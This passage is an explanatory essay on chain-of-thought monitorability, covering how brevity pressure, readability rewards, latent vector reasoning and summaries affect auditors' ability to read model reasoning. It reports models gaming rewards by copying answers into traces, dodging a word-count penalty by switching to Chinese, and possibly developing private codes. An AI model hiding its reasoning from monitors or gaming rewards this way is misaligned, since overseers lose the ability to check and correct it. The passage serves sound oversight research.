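Anwar and colleagues also found that readable text can be uninformative. A judging model scored traces produced after answer-only training on coding tasks at 4 out of 4 for legibility but 0.8 for coverage, or how much of the necessary reasoning they contained.

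### Rewarding the text

Developers could reward readable text directly. According to Sullivan and Koller, DeepSeek tried this with R1-Zero, a model whose traces mixed English and Chinese. Penalizing the mixture made the traces easier to read but lowered performance.

Sullivan and Koller also prove that any cap on drift lowers the best achievable reward, and suggest that developers of leading models can't improve monitorability without harming performance. That doesn't follow, because their measure of drift covers answers as well as traces. Suppose people answer a question correctly 90% of the time, and a model writes exactly the traces they would write but answers more accurately:

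| Model's chance of the right answer | Drift (Kullback–Leibler divergence) |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0 |
| 99% | 0.14 |
| 99.9% | 0.37 |
| 99.99% | 0.60 |

Drift grows without limit as the model approaches certainty, even though the words of its reasoning haven't changed. Sullivan and Koller reply that if a model wrote a typical human trace and then correctly answered a problem people can't solve, its words would have taken on a new meaning. But the model could also write a new and correct argument in plain English, which would count as drift because people rarely write such an argument. Sullivan and Koller haven't yet tested the theorem experimentally.

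A more serious objection to rewarding the text is that it can make traces look better to a reader while making them worse evidence of what the model does. The Frontier Model Forum therefore advises developers, all else equal, not to train traces to "look nice".

Even without that problem, it is hard to reward text for being useful to a reader. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave weaker models the openings of 84,396 reasoning traces and checked whether those models could finish the problems. Scores from open reward models, which developers use to grade text in training, diverged from this measure of usefulness. A developer who trained on those scores might therefore get traces that score well but don't help other readers.

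Roytburg and colleagues say that the most capable and most concise models produced the least useful traces. Across the 12 models they ranked, however, accuracy and usefulness were only weakly negatively correlated (−0.39). The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, came eleventh for usefulness, but Kimi-K2-Thinking, which was among the four most accurate, came first.

### Pressure to be brief

Every token costs time and money, so developers often reward short traces. In one common method, the model attempts the same problem several times, and a correct attempt of length n earns a bonus proportional to

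0.5 − (n − n_min) / (n_max − n_min),

where n_min and n_max are the shortest and longest lengths in the group. Correct attempts of 200, 500 and 800 tokens would score 0.5, 0 and −0.5. A sentence recording which date starts the 30 days costs tokens like any other, and the formula gives no credit for keeping it.

*Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compares this group method with a fixed cut-off and a target length stated in the prompt. It measures faithfulness by how much a trace helps other models predict the trained model's answers in similar cases. Faithfulness fell significantly in 11 of 15 settings, but the group method shortened one Qwen model's traces by 65% and made them slightly more useful for prediction.

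Most of the losses came from models answering less consistently, and no explanation, however long, would let an auditor predict answers that vary at random. For example, before training, an Olmo model classified every patient with a diabetic glucose level as diabetic, and almost nobody else. After training, raised glucose was still the main risk factor in its traces, but the model gave the same answer to the same case only 83.5% of the time, down from 99.4%.

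Traces mostly remained monitorable after training shortened them. A monitor could still tell when a user's opinions had swayed the answer, even from traces up to 70% shorter. Under the tightest length limits, though, it became harder to detect when a misleading sentence in a medical question had caused a wrong answer. For one Qwen model, the monitorability score fell from 0.87 to 0.62. Some traces stopped mentioning the sentence, and others mentioned it as if it merely agreed with the model's own conclusion. The drop depended more on how much training had shortened the traces relative to the original model's than on their final length.

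Crude limits can also have odd effects. Lewis-Lim and colleagues cite a 2025 study by MacDermott and colleagues in which models avoided a word-count penalty by reasoning in Chinese, presumably because Chinese doesn't put spaces between words.

Shorthand may be usable for readers who know the task. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes notes that Astra kept while playing unfamiliar puzzle games. One note was "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", an ordered plan for moving coloured mechanisms. An engineer who knows the game can check this faster than a paragraph, but a newcomer would need a key.

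But at its highest reasoning setting, Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only those visible notes, and 98.6% when OpenAI's system also preserved hidden reasoning between turns and compacted long conversations. The hidden reasoning may be ordinary text, but outsiders can't see it, so an outside auditor who read the notes would miss much of what made the agent succeed.

### Training for informative traces

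Several groups have now trained models to write traces that readers can use. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a trace for making the model's own output more predictable than other traces for the same prompt do. With prompt x, output o, its trace z and n sampled traces z₁ … zₙ, the reward is

r = (1/|o|) · [ln P(o | x, z) − ln((1/n) Σₖ P(o | x, zₖ))],

where |o| is the length of the output.

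Suppose the refund agent writes one trace that counts 36 days from the order and another that counts 25 days from delivery. If it refuses 90% of the time after the first and 10% after the second, its average refusal rate is 50%. A refusal after the first trace then earns a reward of ln(0.9/0.5) ≈ 0.59, before dividing by length. If it refuses 90% of the time after both, perhaps because of an old complaint, the reward is ln(0.9/0.9) = 0. The formula doesn't require a list of bad behaviours, so it might help with faults nobody has thought to look for.

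It also doesn't require words to keep their ordinary meanings, so "lamp" could come to signal a refusal. Anwar and colleagues therefore penalize the model when a given trace starts to lead to different outputs. This discourages private codes but doesn't make them impossible.

Training GPT-OSS-120B to be brief lowered its average monitorability score, which combines legibility and coverage, from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4 on hard science questions. Training it with the new method then recovered 56% of that loss and kept 80% of the token savings. On competition mathematics, the method recovered only 24% of the loss. The original loss was small, and a language model did the scoring, but these results count against the idea that traces must become steadily less informative as they get shorter.

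In their earlier paper, adding a similar reward to otherwise identical training raised coverage from 1.7 to 2.6 on coding tasks and from 1.0 to 2.5 when models translated mathematics into formal statements. Legibility stayed close to 4. Coverage hardly changed on ordinary mathematics problems. An obvious way to game the reward is to state the answer in the trace. When the researchers told a model that predictable answers earned reward, it copied the answer into its trace at least twice in 55% of cases, compared with 4% under the standard prompt. Copying didn't raise the reward much, because an answer that is equally predictable from every trace earns nothing.

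To keep a model's reasoning legible, Jiao, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, had it write each solution together with a frozen copy of its earlier self, with a coin flip deciding which of them wrote each word. Text that the weaker partner couldn't continue would tend to end in a wrong answer. The trained model did about as well alone as one trained normally. When the two alternated reasoning steps, they kept 99.8% of the trained model's solo score, compared with 94.3% after normal training. But the partner began as an identical copy of the model, so the result may not apply to a human reader such as a refund clerk. Jiao and colleagues also acknowledge that a successful handoff doesn't prove that the partner understood the text.

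Yu and colleagues found two simpler measures that made a model's answers depend more on its traces and made the traces clearer to an outside reader. One was showing the model a small set of good worked solutions before answer-only training. The other was adding a reward for those two properties, which did not reduce accuracy.

These experiments show that models can perform better without producing poor traces, at least for the models and tasks tested. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that monitorability improved as models wrote longer traces, and that most leading reasoning models were fairly monitorable. Its newer model Astra has since scored lower on monitorability, so the benefit may not last.

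### A step without words

All of this training assumes that the model writes text. In latent reasoning, it feeds vectors back into itself. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* defines the loop for two such systems, Coconut and CODI. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) writes a latent step as

hₜ = F(x, e₁ … eₜ), eₜ₊₁ = g(hₜ),

where hₜ is the activation at the end of the model's layers F, and g either leaves it alone or adjusts it slightly before it becomes the next input. After a fixed number of such steps, the model goes back to writing words.

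Suppose the refund agent has read the order file, and its activation favours counting from the order date over counting from delivery by 55% to 45%:

| | Written step | Vector step |
|---|---|---|
| What the model passes on | "36 days since the order" | The activation itself |
| What happens to the other count | The text drops it | The vector may keep it |
| What the clerk can do | Notice the word "ordered" and change it | Nothing without a decoder |

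Letting a model reason in activations instead of text appeals to developers because choosing a word discards information. GPT-2 picks each token from a vocabulary of 50,257, so a token can pass on at most about 16 bits. An activation in the largest version of GPT-2 has 1,600 numbers, or 25,600 bits at 16 bits each. The model won't use all that capacity, but it could keep several possibilities open at once. According to Nexairi Mentis' *What Is Neuralese and Why Should You Care?*, Meta's Coconut kept several possibilities open on logic problems that need planning, and it was more accurate and used computing power more efficiently than written reasoning.

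Vector steps also remove a limit on hidden reasoning. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) measure the longest chain of computation a model can perform without an intermediate step that people can read. If we count only layers, a standard 60-layer model can go through 60 before it has to write a token. With 100 vector steps, it could go through about 6,000.

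That figure depends heavily on the assumption that nobody can read the vectors. DiffusionGemma is a Google model that refines many tokens together. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* puts the model's opaque depth at 28.6 times that of a comparable standard model if people can't read its intermediate states, but only 1.1 times if they can.

### Decoding the vectors

Researchers disagree about how readable latent steps are. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) reports that a simple linear map can turn them back into written steps with high fidelity. *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) reports that in existing systems, looking up the most likely tokens recovers only fragments. The dedicated decoder in its own system recovered every intermediate result in the right order on about half the questions. When the researchers changed a value in the problem,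 that system's answers followed the decoded reasoning far more often than those of rival systems did.

Decoded steps, like activation explanations, can have a correct outline but false details. *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (2026) gives examples in which the arithmetic was right but the decoder wrote "Ethan" for "Eliza" and "miles" for "meters", and calls these slips inconsequential. They would be inconsequential to someone who wanted only the answer, but an auditor looking for a wrong unit or date couldn't tell whether the model or the decoder had made the mistake.

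Even a rough reading of a model's latent thinking may still help warn of a wrong answer. In arithmetic examples in *Latent Thinking Optimization* (2025), the correct digit rose to the top of the decoded guesses and stayed there when the model went on to answer correctly, but the guesses kept fluctuating when it went on to answer incorrectly.

Replacing words with discrete symbols doesn't by itself make a model's reasoning readable. The model in *Thinking Without Words* (2026) reasons in invented tokens that start out with no meaning. During training, it came to use one of them far more than the rest. An auditor could count how often that token appears without knowing what it means.

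### Vector messages between agents

Agents can also send each other vectors. In the shop, the first call might pass the second its cache, the activations a model normally stores to avoid processing the same text again. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) explains that copies of one model can share caches directly, while different models generally need a learned translation. *KVMARK* (2026) describes one such system, LatentMAS, as consistently more accurate than text messaging in mathematics, common-sense questions and coding, with no extra training.

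If the first call wrote its note in English and sent the cache as well, the shop could still store the note. But if the sender adds latent steps, the cache includes positions that don't correspond to any text. *Receiver-Conditioned Latent Communication gives 94% CacheBack* (2026) notes that such a position "has no token ID", so the shop would have no text to store for it. The engineer also couldn't correct "36 days since the order" between the calls, and being able to make such corrections was one of the main reasons to chain them.

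### What developers say they do

In a 2026 post for OpenAI, Korbak, Carroll and Baker refer to the company's commitment not to apply optimization pressure directly to the reasoning traces of its leading models. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, gives the reasoning behind this. If training rewards only the results, the trace has no direct incentive to hide anything. But Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also says that the company's ability to rely on traces is "progressively diminishing", and gives three causes:

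- Models now mix reasoning with messages and tool calls, many of which OpenAI has to supervise.
- They are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning.
- They can do much more without writing any reasoning at all.

The first cause is a problem for the policy of not training the trace directly. A refund agent's email needs training for clarity and tone. Because the same model writes the email and the trace, habits it learns from that training may still affect the trace.

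OpenAI calls preserving monitorability "a core goal", and its researcher Tomek Korbak, quoted by The Stack, says that monitoring traces "has no good substitute now". Redwood Research, a safety organization, wants companies to disclose enough about their designs for outsiders to tell whether models could reason or communicate in vectors. Its *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) finds that opaque depth has grown slowly in open models and would probably keep growing slowly with standard designs, while latent reasoning could increase it greatly. Developers can calculate opaque depth before they train a model, when the design is still easy to change.

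In the forum discussion *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* (2026), contributors disagree about what companies should promise. Some want companies to commit to a level of monitorability, by whatever method they choose. Others prefer a promise not to train latent-reasoning models. The second promise seems easier to check, but it wouldn't stop an ordinary model's text from becoming harder to read.

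### Summaries in place of traces

Companies can have a model summarize the trace for users, which gives them readable text without training the trace itself to be readable. Pachocki says OpenAI hid the raw traces of its first reasoning model primarily to protect them from supervision pressure in the long term, and secondarily to stop competitors from training on them. Users who saw the raw text would probably complain about ugly or alarming passages, and the company would be tempted to train the model not to produce such passages.

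This is a sensible division of labour, but it gives outside auditors a text that the system never used. Roytburg and colleagues left out proprietary models because comparing real traces with after-the-fact summaries would have been unfair. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, people judged answers about as well from summaries as from raw traces, but they weren't trying to find out what the model had done.

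The further a trace drifts from plain language, the more a summarizer has to guess. Suppose the refund agent writes "kettle d36 >30, no". A summarizer might turn this into "The kettle was delivered 36 days ago, which is outside the 30-day window." But the "d" could have meant "days", counted from the order date. The clerk would then read a clear sentence containing a mistake about delivery that the agent never made. She could notice the error by checking the order system, but the engineer would look for a misread delivery date and not find one. To avoid this, the shop would need to keep the raw trace and link each sentence of the summary to the words it came from.
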